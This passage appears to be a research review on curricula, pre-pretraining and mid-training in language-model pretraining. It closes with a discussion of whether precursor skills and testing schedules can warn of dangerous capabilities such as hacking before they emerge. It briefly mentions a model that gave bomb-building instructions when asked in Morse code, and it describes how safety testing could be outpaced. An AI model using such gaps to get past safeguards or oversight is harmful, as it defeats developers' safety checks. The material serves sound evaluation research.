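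Sorting also changed the subject matter over time. Under the frequency order, the models saw more code and programming questions early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject. They suggest sorting within each source instead, so the mix of sources stays constant.

### Gains in speed

The best evidence that a curriculum can speed up learning comes from Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 200 models on English web text in *Beyond Random Sampling*. In one experiment, they trained 500-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of six measures of difficulty. For five of the six measures, the sorted run was ahead until about 4 billion tokens. The gap then narrowed, and by the end the sorted runs were level with the shuffled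 one or slightly ahead. The model trained on documents sorted from short to long matched the shuffled run's best score in 27.5 percent fewer steps.

Some of the team's other curricula changed the mix of training data as well as its order. In one, about a quarter of the tokens came from the hardest tenth of the text and less than 1 percent from the easiest tenth. Because the mix also changed, the results don't isolate the effect of order.

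Zhang and colleagues tested whether sorted runs did better only because the text they saw early was better. They took the data these runs had seen before their best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained new models on it. The new models beat the ordinary shuffled run but fell short of the sorted ones, so both the selection of text and its order contributed to the gain.

The advantage lasted longer when sorted text served only as a warm-up. After 10 billion sorted tokens and another 10 billion shuffled ones, the average benchmark score was up to 3.5 percent higher than without the warm-up. The improvement was still about 3.1 percent when training extended to 100 billion tokens.

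A training order can also seem to speed up learning because progress is measured in the wrong units. Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, trained decoders and encoders with 65 million parameters each on 10 million sentences from Italian Wikipedia, going through the data three times. Decoders predict the next token, as GPT models do, and encoders fill in hidden words, as BERT does. The researchers sorted the sentences by length or by one of two readability measures, and also tried each order in reverse. For comparison, they trained 30 models of each kind on randomly ordered data.

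The researchers used probes on the models' internal activity to track 60 properties of sentences, such as length and the presence of a subject. Models that started with the longest sentences seemed to learn many of these properties early. But by the tenth checkpoint, a decoder trained from long to short had seen 55.9 million tokens, compared with 27.6 million for one trained in random order and 6.5 million for one trained from short to long. When the researchers compared models that had seen the same number of tokens, the early lead disappeared for two of the most affected properties.

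At the end of training, the properties used for sorting had benefited most. For instance, sorting partly by word length made it easier to predict word length from a model's activity. Sorting from easy to hard otherwise changed the decoders little. Their rankings of test sentences by prediction difficulty had correlations above 0.93 with those of models trained on randomly ordered data. Reversed orders changed the decoders' rankings more, and the encoders were generally more sensitive to sorting than the decoders.

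### A curriculum by age

*CurLL* used an order based on children's education instead of a score for each text. Its synthetic text covers five stages, one for children up to age 5 and one for each of the next four years. A skill graph divides 32 skills into 128 sub-skills and more than 350 goals, with a subject such as mathematics counted as a separate skill at each stage. The researchers ordered the data only by stage and used the graph to interpret the results.

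Researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on the same text, either shuffled together or presented stage by stage. A language model graded the models' answers from 1 to 5. The models trained stage by stage did better on the later stages but worse on the earlier ones.

*CurLL* presents the first result as better generalization from a progressive order. Recency is a simpler explanation, because the model trained stage by stage had just trained on billions of tokens from the latest stage, while the other model was trained on a mixture until the end. Training on the stages in reverse order would help separate these explanations. If recency is the cause, a model that finishes with the first stage should do best on that stage.

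Forgetting was most severe for physical development among the first-stage skills and for digital literacy among the second-stage skills. These were also the skills that the graph least often lists as prerequisites for later ones. Later text probably gives a model practice at reading and counting but little at using a computer mouse. This fits the evidence that models forget facts when the gap between exposures is too long. So even when an early skill helps with later ones, teaching it first and then dropping it can leave the final model worse at that skill.

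### Formal data before ordinary text

In pre-pretraining, a model trains on artificial data before ordinary text. An early example, *Injecting structural hints* (2023), trained models on a formal language, then on English, Japanese or Basque, to study which kinds of structure help models learn a human language. The ordinary text stays shuffled, so the experiment changes the model's starting point rather than the order of that text. If formal structure is a prerequisite for language skills in the measured sense, those skills should appear earlier in models trained on it first.

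*Logic Before Language* first trained a model on about 2.6 billion tokens of formal derivations. The model saw premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to write the next line. Given "P implies Q" and "P", for example, it could write "Q". The researchers then replaced the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and trained the model on 100 billion tokens of text.

The model reached an average of 80 percent on 17 small language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than one that started from random weights. It finished at 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3. The two models scored nearly the same on the grammar tests that Elgaar and Amiri also used, and both scores had leveled off within 25 billion tokens.

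Pre-pretraining appears to make models both learn faster and perform better at the end, but the 10-point gap could easily change. It comes from one run of each kind, and the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the pre-pretrained models reached 80 percent, which favors those models. One task has a single test item, which is worth almost 6 points if all tasks count equally.

There is no clear sign that the learning order changed. The logic-trained and ordinary models learned the tasks in similar orders (correlation 0.80), about as similar as those of the different models that Liu and colleagues compared. The least similar pair was the logic-trained model and one that started with strings of matched brackets. Their correlation was 0.56, but with only 15 tasks, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

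Other teams disagree about whether pre-pretraining is worthwhile:

| Study | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* | 1 billion parameters | Same loss with a third fewer tokens, after about 1.6 billion tokens of text |
| Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | Same loss with 55% of the usual text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics |
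| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 7 billion | At least 21 billion tokens saved at 3 billion parameters |
| Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* | 881 million | No gain over ordinary text for the same computation |

Stern and colleagues tested four kinds of data, including brackets and code, with up to 50 billion tokens of training. When they gave the artificial data extra computation, some gains appeared but were gone by 1 billion tokens of text. Accounting for the extra computation can't fully explain the disagreement, since training on logic saved far more tokens than the derivations used. The type of artificial data may matter more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* attributes the benefit to practice at retrieving information from far back in the text, rather than to grammar. That would fit the logic-trained model's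 gains in reading comprehension and its near tie on grammar.

The teams also differ on whether models retain what they learn from the artificial data. Stern and colleagues found that models forget it, while Hu and colleagues found that attention heads formed on that data remained important for grammar. Both could be true if a model loses the ability to continue strings of brackets but reuses the same heads for grammar.

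### Why gains often shrink with scale

One reason is that a fixed head start matters less the longer a model trains. Suppose a curriculum gives a model a head start equal to 1 billion tokens of training. Under the Chinchilla scaling law with a data exponent of 0.28, the part of the loss that more data can remove is then 11 percent lower after 2 billion tokens, but only 0.3 percent lower after 100 billion. A study with a short training run can therefore find a large benefit that hardly matters in a long one.

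Small models also have a problem in their last layer that is mostly absent in larger ones. This layer turns the model's internal activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest Pythia model, that activity consists of only 128 numbers, compared with 1,024 at 410 million parameters. With random order, Elgaar and Amiri's smaller models improved at first, but their loss rose again late in training as the last layer deteriorated. Sorting the data largely prevented this. At 410 million parameters the layer deteriorated little, so sorting made little difference, and the same was true of the results in an extra comparison at 1 billion.

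A capable model may also not need to start with easy examples. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models, each with three amounts of data. In every case, either going from hard to easy or using a constant mixture with the same overall contents did at least as well on hard questions as going from easy to hard.

However, Zhang and colleagues still found benefits from ordering the data at 3 billion parameters. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and search that was trained with a curriculum for its first 0.99 trillion tokens. General text was sorted from simple to complex vocabulary, but code and mathematics were mixed in separately because vocabulary is a poor guide to their difficulty. In a controlled comparison, this improved predictions of code and mathematics but made predictions of general text worse by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte.

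### If the order changes but the final model doesn't

Sorting the training data has so far changed the order in which models learn skills less than one might expect, but developers can change it much more by withholding text. Li and colleagues trained a model without material from beyond fifth grade, and it never became good at eighth-grade mathematics. If they had added that material in the last tenth of training, the model could not have learned any skill that depended on it before then.

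If a model that learned a skill later than usual ended up as capable as one trained on shuffled text, then nothing learned afterward required the skill to emerge early. The time at which it emerges would depend on the training schedule as much as on the skill itself. A learning order measured on shuffled data would then be a poor guide to how a model learns when its developers introduce data in stages, and holding back hazardous text until late in training would delay a capability without preventing it.

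Models trained on the same data in different orders may not end up with the same abilities. When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention in BERT for too long, the model never fully recovered, so some structures may have to form early. But that experiment blocked a mechanism rather than changing the order of the text. To test the effect of order directly, researchers would have to withhold the text for one skill until different points in training, keep the total amount the same, and continue each run on a common mixture afterward. Without that last step, the models that saw the text most recently would have an advantage. Developers use this same advantage when they save selected data for the end of pretraining.

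## How the last phase of pretraining changes when skills appear

According to *Zamba* (2024), the developers of the small model MiniCPM published the first detailed account of saving selected text for the end of pretraining. Their method lowers the learning rate slowly over most of the data and then quickly over higher-quality text. This last phase, called mid-training, can raise some scores more than all of the earlier training did. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 24 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens, and 68 percent after mid-training.

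### The steps of mid-training

Soofi S, a German-English model with 31.6 billion parameters, is a clear recent example. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe these steps:

1. Raise the learning rate quickly to a peak of 0.001 and hold it there for 20 trillion tokens of varied text.
2. Switch to a mixture with the best web pages and more code, mathematics, science, worked reasoning and instructions.
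3. Lower the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak over the next 5 trillion tokens.
4. Hold that low rate for another 1.6 trillion tokens of the same mixture.

The OLMo models follow a similar plan, except that their learning rate already declines slowly during the main phase. For Olmo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues assembled 100 billion tokens. About a third came from web pages and scientific documents, 20 percent was code, 19 percent mathematics, 14 percent questions with answers, 8 percent worked reasoning from other language models, and 6 percent instructions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* reuses this mixture in three slightly different versions and averages the weights of the resulting models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger model, with 501 billion parameters, whose mid-training has two stages and includes data on competitive programming and software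 engineering.

Developers combine the lower learning rate with the new data partly because good data are scarce. The mathematics collection for OLMo 2 has 10.7 billion tokens. It would have been less than 0.3 percent of the text if spread over all of pretraining, but it made up 21 percent of a 50-billion-token final phase. Little training follows that phase, so the model also has less chance to forget what it learned. Developers keep general text in the mixture to protect older abilities. Tu and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on synthetic data alone invented more facts and did worse on knowledge tests.

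### Scores before and after

Walsh and colleagues tested OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining and again after mid-training. These are the percentages for three of its four sizes:

| Test | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP (reading, often with arithmetic) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
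| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 82.4 → 83.0 |

Scores on word problems rose by 23 to 43 points, while scores on pronouns rose or fell by less than 2. Ordinary text is full of pronouns, so the selected data added little to what models had already learned about them.

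The smallest model's jump on MMLU is probably a different kind of change. Before mid-training, the model scored about as well as guessing on both MMLU and a set of school science questions. Its score on the science questions then rose from 26 to 51 percent. It may only have learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, as an earlier Olmo model suddenly did.

The figures for the two larger models come from averaging the weights of three or four mid-training runs. Averaging explains little of the jump in scores on word problems. When Walsh and colleagues tested it on six mixtures, it raised the score on 200 of these problems by at most 4 points.

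Reports from 2026 show the same pattern. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model that passes each text through the same layers four times. The model solved 35.3 percent of GSM8K at a pretraining checkpoint and 83.3 percent after pretraining on 210 billion tokens and mid-training on 100 billion. Its MMLU score rose by about nine points. The two GSM8K tests used different prompts, so some of the GSM8K gain may come from the prompt format.

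*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) is rare in reporting scores from during mid-training. Scores on GSM8K and on tests of reading and logical inference rose rapidly at the start, while later gains came more from MMLU. GSM8K scores then fell and recovered only during post-training. The developers suggest that the model had temporarily specialized in the mid-training data rather than lost its mathematical ability. A skill can therefore meet a single-checkpoint criterion early in mid-training and no longer meet it by the end.

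### What the falling learning rate does

*Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a common picture of the loss as a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, random differences between batches make the weights bounce between the walls as they move slowly along the floor. A lower learning rate makes the steps smaller, which lets the weights settle lower between the walls.

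A single steep direction shows how much this can matter. Let *w* be the distance from the valley floor, let the loss be ½*hw*², and let the gradient contain random noise with variance *σ*². Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the noise keeps the average loss above the floor by about

$$\text{excess loss} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

A learning rate *η* ten times lower removes nine-tenths of this excess, even if the model learns nothing new.

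Less noise can also reveal a half-formed skill. Suppose the right token's score is on average 1 unit higher than that of the best wrong token, but noise in the weights makes this lead vary with a standard deviation of 2. The right token then scores highest 69 percent of the time, and if tokens are independent, the model gets a five-token answer entirely right only 16 percent of the time. If the learning rate falls to a sixteenth of its value, the standard deviation drops to 0.5. The right token then scores highest 98 percent of the time, and accuracy on the whole answer rises to 89 percent, although the average lead hasn't changed.

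To find out how much the lower rate contributes in practice, Walsh and colleagues ran the final 50 billion tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model several times, with the same falling rate but different data:

| Data in the final phase | Multiple choice | Written answers | MMLU | 200 word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the phase | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mixture as in pretraining | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
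| Better web pages, more reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web pages and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

Lowering the learning rate while keeping the old data mixture raised multiple-choice scores by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 points under the mathematics mixture. It had no measurable effect on word problems, where a difference of 1.5 points on 200 items is well within chance.

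The high learning rate in the main phase distorts comparisons between models. Walsh and colleagues trained with four different peak rates. Higher rates gave a lower loss early and a higher loss later, but the runs ended at nearly the same loss after the rate had fallen to zero. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports experiments in which the loss dropped by 0.09 to 0.18 while the rate fell, and runs changed rank. Two models compared midway through training may differ mainly in how much noise their learning rates produce.

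### What the new data do

Improvement on word problems depended almost entirely on the data. The mixture with instructions raised the word-problem score by 17.5 points even though it had no mathematics sources. The instructions may have included a few word problems, but part of the gain probably came from learning how to answer a question rather than how to calculate.

Walsh and colleagues also ran much smaller trials. In one, they mixed about 200 million tokens of mathematics with web text, for a total of 576 million tokens, or about 140 steps at the model's usual batch size. The score on the 200 math word problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5 percent. Such a fast gain suggests that the model had already learned much of what it needed during pretraining. The form of the data also made a large difference. After training on a large collection of synthetic word problems with solutions in computer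 code, the model scored 25 percent. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the collection as conversations in ordinary English and trained on that instead, the score was 65.5 percent.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested two deliberately lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens:

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Filling gaps in code | Written answers | Non-science multiple choice |
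|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Without questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 77.4 |

Filling gaps requires a model to write the middle of a program after seeing its beginning and end. The developers introduced this format in mid-training, and the model mid-trained without it scored almost zero, so they largely chose when this skill would appear. The table also shows that the mixture that was best for mathematics and code was worst for everything else.

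The new data can improve a model even when the learning rate doesn't fall. The Japanese research group LLM-jp (2025) tested constant and falling learning rates in mid-training, and its 1.3-billion-parameter model generally improved with more selected data under both. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 1 to 28 percent, and the score of a 7.7-billion-parameter model rose from 15 to 51 percent.

### How much practice the last phase supplies

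A short phase can provide nearly all of a model's practice at a rare skill. Let *f* be the late phase's share of all training tokens, and let *q* be the skill's frequency in each mixture. The late phase then supplies this share of the relevant examples:

$$\text{late share} = \frac{f\,q_{\text{late}}}{f\,q_{\text{late}} + (1-f)\,q_{\text{main}}}$$

Suppose one token in a million in the main mixture exercises a skill, one in a thousand does so in the late phase, and the late phase is 5 percent of training. Then

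$$\frac{0.05 \times 10^{-3}}{0.05 \times 10^{-3} + 0.95 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.98$$

In a run of 4 trillion tokens, the model gets 3.8 million relevant tokens from the main phase and 200 million from the late phase. If it needs 10 million to learn the skill, the main mixture alone would take 10 trillion tokens to provide them. With the late phase, the model gets the remaining 6.2 million within 6.2 billion tokens, 3 percent of the way through that phase. A skill that needs just 3 million relevant tokens would emerge at 3 trillion tokens with or without the late phase.

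Sources labeled as mathematics contributed about 24 billion tokens to OLMo 2's pretraining and 10 billion to one mid-training run, so mid-training supplied about 30 percent of the total. The percentage was probably much higher for a narrow format such as worked solutions to school word problems.

### Why the very end is not the best place

The calculation above treats every example as equally valuable, but a model retains some parts of its training better than others. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this by returning to the training batches after training had ended. If *B*ₜ is the batch from step *t* and *θ*_T are the final weights, the training re-evaluation curve is

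$$L_{\text{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\, \theta_T)$$

The text is shuffled, so batches from different points in training are equally hard on average. A low point on the curve marks data that the finished model retained well.

The researchers expected selected data to help most at the curve's lowest point. To test this, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of code-rich text. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The models that saw this text at the curve's lowest point were best at predicting new code-rich text. They also did better than models trained with the code-rich text spread evenly over the run.

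In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training. The best place for selected data was before the drop, even though the loss on new text kept falling afterward.

The optimizer explains much of this. AdamW, a standard version of Adam, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The final weights are therefore approximately a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update *i* counts for

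$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

Here *λ* is the strength of the shrinkage. An early update counts for little because later steps have worn it away. A very late one counts for little because its learning rate *η*ᵢ was close to zero. For a rate that falls in a straight line to zero, an update made when a fraction *s* of training remains counts for roughly

$$c(s) \propto s\, e^{-s^2/(2\tau)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta_{\max}\,\lambda\,T}$$

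This is largest at *s* = √*τ* and zero at the end of training. With *τ* = 0.01, it peaks when a tenth of training remains.

Older updates also become less useful as the rest of the network changes, which moves the best point somewhat later. Bergsma and colleagues added a correction for this and fitted it to models with 111 million parameters. They then used it to predict the shape of the curve for models up to 30 times larger, with correlations of about 0.98.

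They then continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion rich in mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through worked better than placing it at the end for all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, and they again measured loss on similar text rather than success at a task. The experience of Soofi S's developers fits the theory. They extended training by 0.3 trillion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, then discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement.

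The curve may also explain why two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 responded differently when training ended on practice problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set. The 8-billion-parameter model improved strongly and the 405-billion-parameter model didn't. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the large model's learning rate fell from an already tiny 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens in a batch, this was about three steps, too few and too small to change the model much. The OLMo 2 trial with 576 million tokens had about 140 steps, and its learning rate probably started about 70 times higher.

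The largest Llama model may also have had less to gain. OLMo 2's score on word problems improved by 43 points at 7 billion parameters but by 23 points at 32 billion. Bergsma and colleagues inferred the large model's retention from its published settings rather than measuring it, so separating the two explanations would require a longer final phase on the same model.

### Higher scores without a broader skill

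Some of the data used late in pretraining closely resemble the test questions. OLMo 2's mixture included GSM8K's training problems, 7,924 copies with the numbers changed, and 6.5 billion tokens of similar synthetic problems. For Olmo 3, the developers generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 in MATH's training set. Training on such problems can teach a model real mathematics, but also how to handle one type of question.

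Olmo 3 32B solves 80.6 percent of GSM8K but 61.2 percent of GSM Symbolic, a benchmark made of new versions of GSM8K problems. Some of the new versions are harder, and models from other developers show similar gaps, so the difference doesn't measure overfitting alone. The gap is still a reason not to treat a GSM8K score as a measure of general arithmetic reasoning.

Actual test questions can also end up in the data. Ettinger and colleagues compared mid-training with and without the passages they had found to overlap with benchmarks. Scores on DROP and two other benchmarks were substantially higher with the overlap. This doesn't prove memorization, because removing the overlap also removed over 60,000 legitimate practice examples for DROP. All of GSM8K had leaked into the data too, but the model did better on it after the removal, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format from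 the test.

Format can hide a skill as well. When Ettinger and colleagues included the special markers that separate chat turns in the training data, the model started producing them in its answers. The scoring program could no longer find the answers, and the model's GSM8K score fell from 49 percent to zero. With the same template in plain text, the score was 46 percent. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the model's mathematical ability from the fall to zero.

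Mid-training partly teaches a model how to set out a solution. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, found that mid-training moved a model's token probabilities much closer to those of the version that later went through reinforcement learning. Before mid-training, the later version's advantage was concentrated in a few tokens, such as "Therefore" and "So". A model that has learned to write out its steps can solve more problems, but this is a narrower change than learning mathematics. Scores during mid-training are also an imperfect guide to later performance. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), scores on tests of how well a model would respond to post-training improved during mid-training, but they predicted the eventual results too poorly to guide decisions about the data.

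### Learning orders measured before the last phase

The study that found a largely shared learning order across nine models used checkpoints from the first trillion tokens, long before OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 reached mid-training. The order therefore reflects what models learn from the main pretraining mixtures. Tasks that a model hadn't learned by the last checkpoint are tied for last, and a late phase can change where those tasks rank.

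Mid-training changed the order of skills in OLMo 2's smallest model. At the end of pretraining, the model scored lower on word problems than on any of the other nine benchmarks, and well below its scores on reading and factual questions. After mid-training, word problems ranked sixth, ahead of both. If a skill counts as learned at 40 percent, the model learns word problems during mid-training and never learns to answer DROP's reading questions, the opposite of what its pretraining scores would have suggested. Mid-training does not change when a model learned earlier skills, such as copying and basic grammar. An order measured on early checkpoints is therefore most reliable for common, simple skills and least reliable for mathematics and code, which developers add at the end.

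The learning rate also makes those early measurements less exact. Ettinger and colleagues note that it strongly affects scores in the middle of pretraining. For a 7-billion-parameter model, developers can branch off a copy at regular intervals, train it while lowering the learning rate to zero, and test the result. Twenty such branches of 50 billion tokens each would add a trillion tokens, about a quarter of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining. Branching would have taken too much compute for Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

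Branches that continue on the main mixture would show which skills the noise was masking. Short branches on selected data would instead show how early in pretraining a model becomes able to learn word problems within 140 steps.

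## Whether easier skills give warning of dangerous ones

If a model learns an easy skill before a dangerous one, developers who test for the easy skill could prepare safeguards in time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) includes leading indicators of this kind among the things to consider when planning tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, starts with cheap preliminary tests and places "pre-hazard" thresholds below the thresholds for hazardous capabilities. The argument for relying on such tests has four premises:

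1. The dangerous capability has component skills that testers can name and test.
2. The model learns those components first.
3. The gap between the components and the capability is longer than the interval between tests.
4. An order seen in earlier models holds for the next one, whose training data differ.

All four have to hold for the same capability. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold only 41 percent of the time.

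### Component skills that testers can name

Computer hacking suits the first premise well, because an attack has recognizable steps. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes tests in which four models with downloadable weights tried to break into ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a site where people learn hacking. When a model failed a step, the testers gave it the correct result and let it try the next one. No model took full control of any machine, but on average they completed 41 to 54 percent of the steps. All four would have scored zero on a test that counted only complete attacks.

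Scores on single steps can still be a poor guide to success on a whole attack, for the same reason that exact matching can make gradual learning look sudden. If an attack has six independent steps, raising success on each step from 70 to 90 percent raises success on the whole attack from 12 to 53 percent. Because Meta's testers supplied the missing results, they also didn't test whether a model could build on its own earlier work over a long sequence, which a real attack requires. They could test this by asking for two or three steps in a row without help, but testers can only include the components they think of.

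Knowledge of a subject looks like an obvious component and is easy to test. Yet among Meta's four models, those that knew more about cybersecurity were not better at it. The table compares their scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with their results on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, at which each model had ten attempts:

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench total | Easy | Medium | Hard |
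|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 6 of 14 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 8 |

A tester who had used the knowledge questions as a precursor would have ranked Llama 4 Maverick closest to practical hacking skill, when it was the furthest away. But results from four finished models can't show that knowledge is useless for hacking.

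### Whether the model learns the components first

The second premise has some support from arithmetic alone, because a model can't reach a given accuracy on a task with several required steps before it reaches that accuracy on each step. There is also direct evidence for one skill, copying. Howe, who used previous-token heads to forecast when small models would learn to copy, checked whether the head also forms before copying in published checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. The head never formed later than copying. The OLMo 2 model had the head after 1 billion tokens of training but could not yet copy, and it could copy by 21 billion.

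The arithmetic applies only if the model does the task by following those steps, and models find shortcuts. In Liu and colleagues' collection, 22 of 76 composites emerged before at least one of their components. Testers may also choose a precursor only because people find it easier, which is a weaker reason. Cybench sorts its challenges by how quickly people solved them in competition, but three of Meta's four models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Each of those results depends on a single hard challenge, so the reversal could be luck. Still, these models did not need to do well on the medium challenges before they could solve a hard one.

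A partial remedy is to watch several components and treat the first one to appear as a warning. If each of three components had a 30 percent chance of arriving after the dangerous capability, and the chances were independent, all three would be late only 2.7 percent of the time. In practice, the chances may not be independent, because one unexpected shortcut could make all three late.

Watching more components also produces more false alarms. To measure these, Howe trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the first artificial language, the previous-token head never formed in these networks. In a second language, where attention to the previous token helped with other predictions, the head formed in all ten such networks. Howe then required a second sign at the same checkpoint, a slight improvement in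 copying itself. The two signs together gave no false alarms and appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the ability to copy.

Ordinary programming would be a poor warning sign of hacking for the same reason. Models probably learn to program before they learn to hack, but nearly every model trained on code learns to program, so this is only weak evidence that hacking will follow soon.

### The gap and the interval between tests

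Let *T*_P be the time when the precursor emerges, *T*_D the time when the dangerous capability emerges, Δ the interval between tests, and *R* the amount of training that goes by while the developer responds. In the worst case, the precursor emerges just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The developer is sure to be ready in time only if

$$T_D - T_P > \Delta + R$$

Suppose a dangerous skill appears 300 billion training tokens after its precursor, and training advances 150 billion tokens while the developer prepares safeguards. If the developer tests every 100 billion tokens, the safeguards will be ready with at least 50 billion tokens to spare, but if it tests every 200 billion, they could be 50 billion tokens too late. If the developer pauses training when it detects the precursor, the response takes no tokens (*R* is zero), so the interval between tests only has to be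 shorter than the gap between the two skills.

Howe's experiments are encouraging about the gap between an early signal and the skill it predicts, at least for copying. They also show why a correlation is not enough. The training loss and the previous-token head were equally good at predicting the order in which the 30 runs would learn to copy, but the loss did so a median of only 50 steps ahead, compared with 975 for the head.

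The length of the gap depended on how long the ability took to emerge. Across 80 runs, the precursor typically appeared about 84 percent of the way to it:

$$T_D \approx 1.19\, T_P$$

Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for other skills. If it did, the warning would come about 630 billion tokens before a capability that emerged at 4 trillion tokens, but only 16 billion tokens before one that emerged at 100 billion.

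Howe could choose a good precursor because earlier researchers had figured out how copying works. Most dangerous capabilities have no such known precursor. Developers of the largest models also train each one only once, so they have no matching runs without the capability in which to count false alarms.

Training on selected data can shrink the gap drastically. OLMo 2 more than doubled its score on school word problems in about 140 steps of mid-training, few enough that they would fit easily between two tests. But developers know in advance when they will change the data, so they can schedule extra tests then.

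Weak tests can make the gap between learning an easier skill and a dangerous one look longer than it is. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. For example, nobody discovered until after one system's release that it gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code. If testers find a dangerous capability long after the model acquires it, the easier skill will seem to have given a warning even though it may not have.

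### How often developers test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that earlier policies typically called for tests during training and both before and after deployment. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was unusually close to the inequality above. It called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods), even in the middle of a run. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer before the danger level, so after a fourfold increase a model would still have been a factor of 1.5 short of that level at its next test.

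Anthropic could not establish the buffer, and its tests in one domain relied on rough predictions instead, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, still lists a preliminary check for models that were four times more capable on automated tests or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning.

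The 2026 frameworks are less specific about timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a public Risk Report every three to six months but sets no testing interval in tokens, steps or computation. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic may well test its models more often than it reports on them.

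Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to requiring tests on checkpoints. Google assesses risks on "various checkpoints" and tests a new frontier model before its first external release. At the end of a post-training run for a later version, it checks several checkpoints for large changes in capability. It also sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert threshold can be a lower score on a test of the dangerous capability itself, in which case the warning doesn't depend on the first two premises but still depends on the third. The framework sets no fixed interval between tests, although Google can test more often if progress is using up its safety buffer.

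In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At the time, the company was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

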